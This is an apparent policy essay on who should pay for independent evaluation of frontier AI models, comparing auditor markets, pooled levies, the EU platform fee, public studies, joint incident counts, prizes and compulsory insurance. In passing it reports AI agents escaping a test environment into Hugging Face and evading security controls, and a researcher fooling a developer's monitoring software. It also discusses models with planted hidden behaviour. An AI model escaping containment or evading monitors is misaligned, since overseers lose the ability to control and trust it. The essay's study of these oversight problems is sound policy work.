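A pledge can bring in auditors much faster than a new public body. The companies that signed the accord are due to have auditors three months after signing, while California needs until 2028 to decide who qualifies as an IVO. A fund that chose the evaluators itself would need a law, a budget and staff, and Italy's medicines agency had all three and still left money unspent for a long time. Because new models appear every few months, a mediocre audit in 2027 could prevent more harm than a good one in 2030.

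Developers also know more than most officials about who can evaluate a frontier model. The Illinois agency that will receive the audit reports spends much of its time preparing for tornadoes and floods, so if it had to pick the auditors, it might choose a large, well-known firm over a small one that understood the technology. Developers have reason to pick a competent auditor, who may find a flaw before an attacker does. Cooley adds that a rigorous audit can find weaknesses in a developer's risk management before they lead to enforcement or lawsuits, and can raise confidence among customers and investors.

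Guaranteed demand should also increase the supply of auditors. A firm that expects several large contracts a year from 2028 can start hiring and training people now, which a non-profit funded by short-term grants can rarely do.

The cost to taxpayers is small. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimate that an earlier version of the auditor register would cost the state agency between $5 million and $10 million a year. Registration fees are meant to help cover the register's cost. If 50 auditors split $5 million a year equally, each would owe $100,000. That fee would be minor for a large accounting firm but might keep a small non-profit from registering.

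### What the payment rules leave out

Illinois and SB 813 both forbid making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's result. The rule is sensible, but such payment is fairly rare. An auditor may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again, as many of Gujarat's auditors were.

Suppose an audit firm makes $1 million a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five years (invented figures). If a harsh first report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, the firm loses about $1.2 million in expected profit over the remaining four years. This loss does not count as the kind of result-dependent payment the law forbids. The pressure is worse than in accounting because there are so few customers. An accountant who loses one client can look for another among thousands of companies, but only a handful of developers are large enough to need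 an Illinois audit.

The shortage of auditors could instead protect their independence for a while. If only three or four firms can do the work, a developer that dismisses one has few alternatives, and a firm with plenty of other work has less to lose by being frank. This protection would weaken as more firms entered the market, which the new laws encourage.

Supporters of audits reply that auditors have a reputation to protect. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for these laws, compares AI auditors with the big accounting firms and notes that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But Andersen's reputation did not stop it from approving those accounts, and Congress responded to the scandal by creating the accounting oversight board. Neither the Illinois Act nor SB 813 provides for routine re-checks of finished audits, and the official summary of AB 1405 does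 not mention any.

Accountants can also check a company's books against detailed rules that took decades to develop. The Illinois Act tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but these were not written to settle whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 partly for this reason. According to Citizen Portal, its representative, Laura Bennett, called the bill premature and warned that a register without clear standards would lead to audits of uneven quality. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but the market for SOC 2 reports supports her warning, since customers there often cannot tell a quick audit from a careful one. Desai reports that the accountants' institute behind SOC 2 has now partnered with a company called AIUC to offer SOC 2 examinations together with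 a certificate for AI agents, which includes new technical tests every quarter. Regular retesting would improve on a yearly look at documents if buyers read the results.

Cooley also warns developers that regulators can use an audit report to guide their investigations, and that the report can become evidence in a lawsuit. A developer that heeds this warning has a reason to choose an auditor who examines less, and the Illinois Act lets the developer choose. California's agency could limit this for IVOs when it writes its criteria, because SB 813 requires it to consider whether financial relationships affect an auditor's judgement. For example, it could refuse to designate a firm that earns more from selling other services to a developer than from auditing it.

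## Ways to pay for the evaluation of frontier AI

The new laws and pledges mostly leave developers to choose and pay their own auditors. Researchers and lawyers have proposed other arrangements, and governments could also adapt the joint studies and prizes that have produced evidence about drugs and software. The table shows who would make each decision.

| | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who chooses the question | Who may publish |
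|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy into a pooled fund | Developers, by law | Fund | Lawmakers and standards bodies | Regulators see everything, the public a summary |
| Publicly funded study | Taxpayers | Government institute or grant-maker | Institute or grant-maker | Institute or researchers |
| Mandated joint study | Developers, by order | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator |
| Prize | Whoever offers it | Nobody, since anyone may enter | Whoever offers it | Depends on the contest rules |
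| Compulsory insurance | Developer, through its premium | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer, if the law requires disclosure |

Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these payment methods because there is still little evidence for choosing among them. But they think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because an insurer gains more from an accurate assessment than from a satisfied client.

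### The AI Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, mostly spending on data centres and chips. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and set minimum qualifications for evaluators. An evaluator that worked with only one developer would have to stop working with it after a set period. Evaluators would also have a protected way to report interference.

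The proposal uses the German inspection bodies known as TÜV as its example. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery and killed one person. More than twenty business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and this association grew into the first TÜV. The owners had a strong reason to join, because a boiler explosion could destroy their own property. But a developer whose model helps someone attack a hospital may lose much less than the hospital.

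### What 0.05 per cent would raise

Koivula and Tlaie estimated that each company would pay about $10 million to $50 million, which is 0.05 per cent of the top companies' capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. But the spending figures appear to cover all of the companies' capital spending, which for Amazon includes warehouses. If half of it had been for general-purpose AI, a share chosen only for illustration, the payments would have been about $5 million to $25 million.

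Spending has risen since then, so the same percentage would now raise far more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists four companies' forecasts, made in October, of their spending this year.

| | Capital spending in 2026 | 0.05 per cent of it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $110 million |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $98–103 million |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $85 million |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $68–73 million |
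| Total | $720–740 billion | $360–370 million |

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts five companies' spending at up to $828 billion, which would bring in $414 million. Even if only half of the four companies' spending counted as general-purpose AI, they would together owe at least $180 million.

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from Fitzgerald's table, although they make some of the most capable models. Both rent much of their computing from other companies, and rent does not normally count as capital spending. A charge on capital spending would therefore fall heavily on Amazon and Microsoft for building data centres that other developers use. A fairer charge would be based on the computing each developer uses to train and run its models, whether owned or rented. The fund would then need a way to check what developers reported.

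The fund's income from capital spending could also fall even if the need for evaluation did not. If investors lost patience and companies halved their construction next year, the fund would lose half its income while existing models stayed in use.

For now, the fund would probably run out of evaluators before it ran out of money. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full time on frontier AI safety evaluation at specialist non-profits and government institutes. If an evaluator costs $300,000 a year (an invented figure), $360 million would pay for 1,200 of them. A rate of 0.01 per cent would raise about $72 million, enough for 240 people, and the fund could raise the rate as more people trained. Italy's medicines agency had a levy that brought in money faster than the agency could spend it.

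### A fund that developers cannot leave

The AI Assessment Fund would start with voluntary contributions, so a developer could stop paying after a report it disliked. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions about what users may post, partly avoids this problem. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta put $130 million into a trust to fund the board's first six years and cannot take the money back. The board can therefore criticise Meta without losing that money, but it still depends on Meta to add more later.

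Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes AI companies pay in advance for evaluations of their models. Two separately managed bodies would run the scheme. An oversight body would decide which evaluators are qualified and check the quality of their work. A fund administrator would collect the fees, assign an evaluator to each job and pay for the work. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the administrator, and a public body would approve its budget and fees. Companies would pay more if their models needed more work to assess.

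Suppose a developer is about to release a model that needs an evaluation. Qualified evaluators send the administrator their plans and prices. A committee rejects any plan that is technically weak or insecure, then compares the prices of the rest or rotates the work among equally good evaluators. The developer can object if the chosen evaluator has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a replacement. The administrator pays in stages, for example when the evaluator finishes collecting data and when it delivers the final report. The administrator does not need to see the findings, so it can't reward favorable ones.

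The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

- Core verification pays for the regular evaluations.
- A protected reserve pays for repeat tests and for investigating incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator can block this work.
- Grants pay for new methods, training and help for new evaluators.
- Public reporting pays for combining the findings and publishing them.
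- Administration covers assigning the work, security, financial audits and appeals.

The reserve is a particularly good idea because it keeps first evaluations from using up the money for re-checking, which was part of the package that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. A separate account for grants also protects research on new methods, which an administrator might otherwise postpone whenever a new model needed testing.

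The strongest objection is that one administrator would control most of the work. An evaluator that annoyed the administrator could lose nearly all its income, much as a Gujarat auditor could lose work by annoying factories. A government might also press the administrator to favour certain evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues admit that political conflicts of interest are harder to detect and contain than financial ones. The main protections they propose are published rules for assigning work, fixed terms for committee members and yearly outside audits of the accounts, which would make favouritism easier to notice. It would also help if donors kept funding some evaluators separately, so that those evaluators could criticise the fund without risking their income.

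Under the scheme, companies could not suppress findings. Regulators and courts could see the findings in full, but the public would get only a statement about each product and combined findings that did not name companies. A buyer could not easily use the combined findings to compare two developers in the way that car buyers can compare crash ratings.

Most of these bodies do not exist yet, and a law to create them could take years. Meanwhile, developers will keep hiring auditors of their own choice.

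### Europe's fee on large platforms

The European Union already charges technology companies for their own supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission collects a yearly fee from every online platform and search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the fee rules reproduced by Eurlexa, the Commission estimates what supervision will cost the following year, divides this by the number of services, and adjusts each share for the number of users. No company has to pay more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide profit (Euronews, 2025).

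One advantage over the AI Assessment Fund is that the Commission decides what the work will cost before sharing out the bill, so its income does not jump when companies build more data centres.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) says that the Commission charged €54.8 million in fees in 2025 and that every company paid on time. That averages about €2.3 million for each of the 24 services covered at the end of the year. Fees charged in 2024 paid for about 138 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025, along with computer systems and outside experts. In 2025 the Commission also sent companies more than 80 requests for information and imposed its first fine under the Act.

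Supervision cost €42.6 million in 2025, below the forecast of €58.2 million, partly because the Commission hired people later than planned. The Commission will put the surplus towards its 2027 costs, which should reduce what companies owe. Italy's levy has no such correction, so companies there keep paying the full rate while the money remains unspent.

Meta and TikTok challenged the first year's fees in court, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled them. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the individual decisions sent to each company, but the law required a more formal kind of rule. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that the judges found nothing wrong with the duty to pay. They left the charges in force for a limited time while the Commission corrected its procedure. Both cases are now under appeal.

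By March 2026 there were eleven cases, including the two appeals. The companies suing were Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat. Some now also dispute how the Commission counts users and whether it may use a whole corporate group's profits to set the limit, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

The platforms are rich and still sued over a few million euros, so AI developers would probably sue over $100 million. A law creating an AI levy should therefore set out the formula in detail. It should also make companies pay while their cases are pending, as the platforms have done, because a lawsuit could otherwise leave evaluators without money for years.

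An AI developer should soon become subject to the fee. In August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU (PPC Land, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). Based on user numbers alone, OpenAI's share of the fee would be large. But the limit on the fee depends on profit, so a developer that loses money could owe little or nothing, however many users it has. A levy on AI developers should avoid a profit-based limit, since some companies with the riskiest models may not make a profit for years.

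The fee pays only for the Commission's supervision, and each platform still hires its own auditor. In July 2025 the Commission had no plans for a similar fee under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*.

### Studies that governments pay for

Some questions about AI are awkward for every developer, such as whether heavy use of chatbots makes people dependent on them or more likely to harm themselves. Brundage and colleagues include such effects among the four kinds of risk that audits should cover. A large, careful study of these effects might hurt the industry as a whole, and no developer has much to gain from one, just as the makers of newer blood-pressure drugs had little to gain from ALLHAT.

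A government could run a study itself or pay a university to do it. For example, researchers could randomly offer half of a group of heavy AI users help with cutting down, then follow everyone for a year. If the study included 10,000 people and cost $1,000 a person (both figures are invented), the total would be $10 million. The researchers could recruit people directly, so they would not need a developer's permission, and developers could not stop them from publishing.

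The same money could pay for work that is too expensive for most non-profits. A trial big enough to detect whether AI raises novices' success rate at dangerous laboratory tasks from 5 to 10 per cent needs about 860 people. If pay, supervision and laboratory space cost $15,000 per person, an illustrative figure, the trial would cost about $13 million. Britain's AI Security Institute had one of the largest budgets in the field, £66 million a year, when Brundage and colleagues wrote, so it could afford a trial like this only occasionally.

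Other countries benefit from such studies without paying, so each government has a reason to wait for another to fund them. Governments can reduce this problem by sharing the work. In July 2025, nine members of an international network of government AI institutes, including Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, announced a joint test of AI agents. Each member contributed, and all of them could use the results.

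The best argument against relying on public studies is that funding a study does not guarantee access to the model. Outside the EU, a government institute generally needs a developer's agreement to examine an unreleased model. Released models can also be difficult to study. Brundage and colleagues list developers that changed a model halfway through an evaluation, limited how many questions evaluators could ask, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their computers were busy. Any of these could ruin a trial that took a year to prepare.

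A government could partly answer this objection by requiring developers to keep a fixed version of each major model available to approved researchers. It could also start with questions that need no special access, such as the one about dependence. But public institutes may be reluctant to embarrass companies that their government wants to support, and Brundage and colleagues found that governments seldom publish much about their evaluations. For an unwelcome question, a grant that guarantees outside researchers the right to publish would be safer than a study inside a ministry. That right would still need an exception for details that could help someone build a weapon.

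### One study for every developer

A public study cannot easily measure how often AI agents do something dangerous while working inside a developer's offices, because only the developer has the records. A regulator could order every large developer to count the same kinds of incident in the same way, as the FDA did with the makers of asthma inhalers.

The regulator would first define the incidents to look for, such as an agent getting around a security control without permission. Each developer would then pay to search a set number of its agents' tasks for these incidents, and a joint committee of outside experts would decide which cases counted. The regulator would publish each developer's results and the total.

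Pooling the data matters because serious incidents may be rare. If an incident happens at a rate *r* per task, the chance of seeing none in *n* tasks is about *e*^(−*rn*). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below *r*, having seen no incidents, a study therefore needs about

*n* = 3 / *r*

tasks. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes 3 million tasks, or 600,000 from each of five developers. A single developer's 600,000 tasks could rule out only a rate of five in a million. The combined figure describes the average across the five, so one unusually dangerous model could still hide in it, which is why the separate results matter too.

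The calculation also assumes that the search catches every incident. A METR researcher fooled Anthropic's monitoring software with modest effort, so the committee should plant some false incidents in the records and see how many each developer finds.

No regulator currently has the power to order a particular study from several AI developers. The audit laws in Illinois and California do not grant it, and neither does New York's law on safety reporting. In the United States, Congress would probably have to create this power. It could do so in the proposed FRONTIER Act, which, according to Kalkar and colleagues, already calls for licensed bodies to assess the largest developers every six months. The European Commission comes closest, because it can demand access to a model and examine it, and could run the same test on several models, but it would have to pay for the tests.

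Britain's financial regulator can make a bank pay for a review by a skilled person, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar power for AI. They note that a law would have to define the grounds for ordering a review. Otherwise, a developer might face a review for displeasing a minister, or might never face one.

Delay is the most serious problem. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a new model about every two months on average. A year-long study would therefore describe a model about six releases old. Developers would also control the records and have little reason to hurry. The opioid makers, for example, took twelve years over a joint study that could only hurt them.

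A regulator could reduce the delay by ordering a short count of incidents every three months instead of one long study. Repeating the count would also show whether incidents were becoming more common as models improved, which may be more useful than a precise figure for one old model. To enforce this, the law could bar a developer from releasing its next major model until it had submitted the latest count. That would be a much stronger threat than the fines the FDA never imposed.

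### Prizes for methods and for failures

Nobody knows in advance who will invent a good way to detect hidden behavior in a model, so a prize may suit that problem better than a contract. The funder could train a set of models, secretly give some of them a harmful behavior, and pay the team whose method identified those models most accurately. Entries would be easy to score because the funder knows which models have the behavior.

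Contest scores can overstate how well a method will work in everyday use, where harmful models may be rarer. Suppose 20 of the 100 models in a contest have the harmful habit. The winning method finds 16 of these and wrongly flags 4 of the 80 harmless ones, so 80 per cent of the models it flags are harmful. People then use it on 1,000 real models, of which only 10 have such a habit. At the same error rates, it finds 8 of these and wrongly flags about 50 harmless ones, so only about 14 per cent of the models it flags are harmful. A funder that wants a method for everyday use should therefore include many more harmless models in the contest and penalise false alarms heavily.

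A prize could also reward people for finding failures in real models, as a bug bounty does. Kalkar and colleagues oppose paying evaluators more for finding more failures. An auditor paid this way would have reason to exaggerate small problems and to look for many easy ones instead of a few serious ones. Its report would be as hard to trust as one from an auditor whose pay depended on favorable findings.

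Separating the two jobs largely answers this objection. An auditor can earn a fixed fee for a complete assessment, whatever the findings, while others can earn bounties for finding failures the auditor missed. Readers don't need to trust the bounty hunters' overall judgement, because each must demonstrate a specific failure that someone else can reproduce.

Bounty hunters need legal protection. Testing a model's defences can mean breaking the developer's terms of use, and the developer could close their accounts or sue them. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice. Without that protection, only hunters invited by the developer could safely look for failures, so the developer would again decide who tested its product.

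The pooled fund's grant account could sensibly pay for contests to find new test methods, since every developer and evaluator could use a good one. Contests would be a poor way to fund routine tests, because no team would reliably do the dull work of confirming that an ordinary update had changed nothing.

### Insurance that developers have to buy

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants to give the evaluator's job to someone who loses money when an evaluation is wrong. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes requiring developers to buy insurance against the harm they cause to others. An insurer that underestimates the risk pays more in claims than it collected in premiums, and one that overestimates it loses the developer to a cheaper insurer.

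The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, neither of which requires it to judge whether a model is safe. The insurer would examine the developer or hire an evaluator to do it. It would base the premium on factors such as the model's abilities, its test results and how customers use it, and could refuse to renew the policy unless the developer fixed a problem. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. A major change, such as training a much more powerful model or letting anyone download one, would lead to a new assessment.

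Under Weil's plan, a developer whose risks were hard to judge would pay more. This could reverse the effect in Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, where insurance at an average price makes it attractive to stay ignorant of one's risk. If staying ignorant costs more than the average price, a developer can save money by studying its risks.

Critics doubt that insurers can price a risk with so little history. Weil answers that insurers covered satellites before there was any record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. The German insurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI models since 2018. But some insurers seem less eager, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on pending requests from insurers about excluding AI risks from their policies.

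Insurance is also limited by the liability it covers. If courts hold developers liable only for carelessness, insurers have no reason to study harm that a careful developer might still cause. Koivula and Tlaie want insurers to offer discounts for independent evaluation, but they say clear liability laws would have to come first.

### Why the premium misses the worst risks

Weil concedes that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks. An insurer can lose no more than it has, so harm beyond that amount does not affect its price. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that a model causes $1 trillion of harm, and the insurer can pay at most $50 billion (these figures are invented). The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $50 million of it. A $30 million study that led to halving the risk would reduce expected harm by $500 million in the first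 year, but it would save the insurer only $25 million, so the insurer would not buy it.

For a more ordinary risk, such as a one-in-ten chance each year of $1 billion of harm, the insurer could cover the whole loss and would expect to pay $100 million a year. A $30 million study that halved the risk would save it $50 million a year, so it would fund the study. Insurance should therefore produce plenty of evidence about frequent, moderate harm and much less about catastrophes.

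Weil's main reply is that the precautions an insurer would demand to avoid ordinary claims would also make the worst accidents less likely. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Weil argues that weak safeguards and poor containment made this possible, and that the gravest accidents would involve the same failures. This is plausible for rogue agents but less convincing for a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus, because that ability might cause no insurance claims until it caused an enormous one.

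Weil also suggests ways to make developers account for more of the extreme risk. One is for courts to impose extra damages after a near miss. In the invented example, if near misses happened once every 20 years, there would be 50 for every catastrophe. Damages of $20 billion for each near miss, which the largest developers might be able to pay, would make the expected cost $1 billion a year, the same as the expected harm. But a court would have to estimate how close the near miss had come to catastrophe and how much harm it might have done.

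Another suggestion is to make all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do after an accident at any reactor. Each developer would then have a reason to care about its rivals' safety, and perhaps to help pay for studies of shared hazards. Weil also mentions a public backstop like the American scheme for terrorism insurance, in which the government shares extreme losses. A backstop would help victims but give insurers no extra reason to investigate unless the government charged for the risk it took on.

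An insurer may not want to share what it learns with its competitors. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. Weil would also keep public oversight for risks that premiums do not reflect. Under this proposal, public bodies would still do much of the work on catastrophes.

### Tests that cannot show a model is safe

All these arrangements face the objection that nobody yet knows how to show that a frontier model is safe. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model may be capable of worse behaviour than the worst an evaluator finds. Even an honest, well-funded evaluator would have this problem.

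Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of confidence that an audit could provide. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically or practically possible, so a pooled fund could not buy an audit at those levels today, though it could prevent companies from influencing auditors with the promise of more work.

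Better funding could also make weak tests look stronger. The public might reasonably trust a report from an independent fund more than one from a developer, even if both used the same poor benchmark. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to say when no reliable method exists for answering a question. They would also let evaluators report that the evidence was insufficient to reach a conclusion, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information.

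The objection is a good reason not to treat any evaluation as a guarantee, but evaluation is still useful. A test can show that a model is dangerous even if no test can show that it is safe, and an audit can establish that a promised safeguard was switched off. The objection also strengthens the case for spending on evaluation methods now. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research and trial audits aimed at the top two levels. A levy that paid only for existing tests would do little to make those levels possible.

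### Matching the payment to the evidence

A levy is the most natural way to pay for evaluations that every developer needs several times a year, while a prize suits a method nobody has invented yet. Evidence about rare catastrophes is the hardest to pay for, because insurers would bear too little of the cost and a single developer may have too little data.

| | Routine checks | New methods | Rare harms | Unwelcome questions |
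|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy into a pooled fund | Best choice, with some money kept for re-checks | Good, if grants have their own account | Can pay for the work but needs developers' records | Good, if developers do not govern the fund |
| Publicly funded study | Useful mainly for spot checks | Good for slow or expensive research | Good where researchers can study released products | Best choice, with a guaranteed right to publish |
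| Mandated joint study | Too cumbersome | Poor | Best choice for incidents inside developers | Possible, but only with firm deadlines |
| Prize | Poor, because a clean result earns nothing | Best choice where a judge can check the answer | Can find an example but not measure how often it happens | Possible, if the law protects those who search |
| Compulsory insurance | Good for frequent, moderate harm | Some, where better tests would improve prices | Poor for catastrophes | Poor, unless insurers must disclose what they find |
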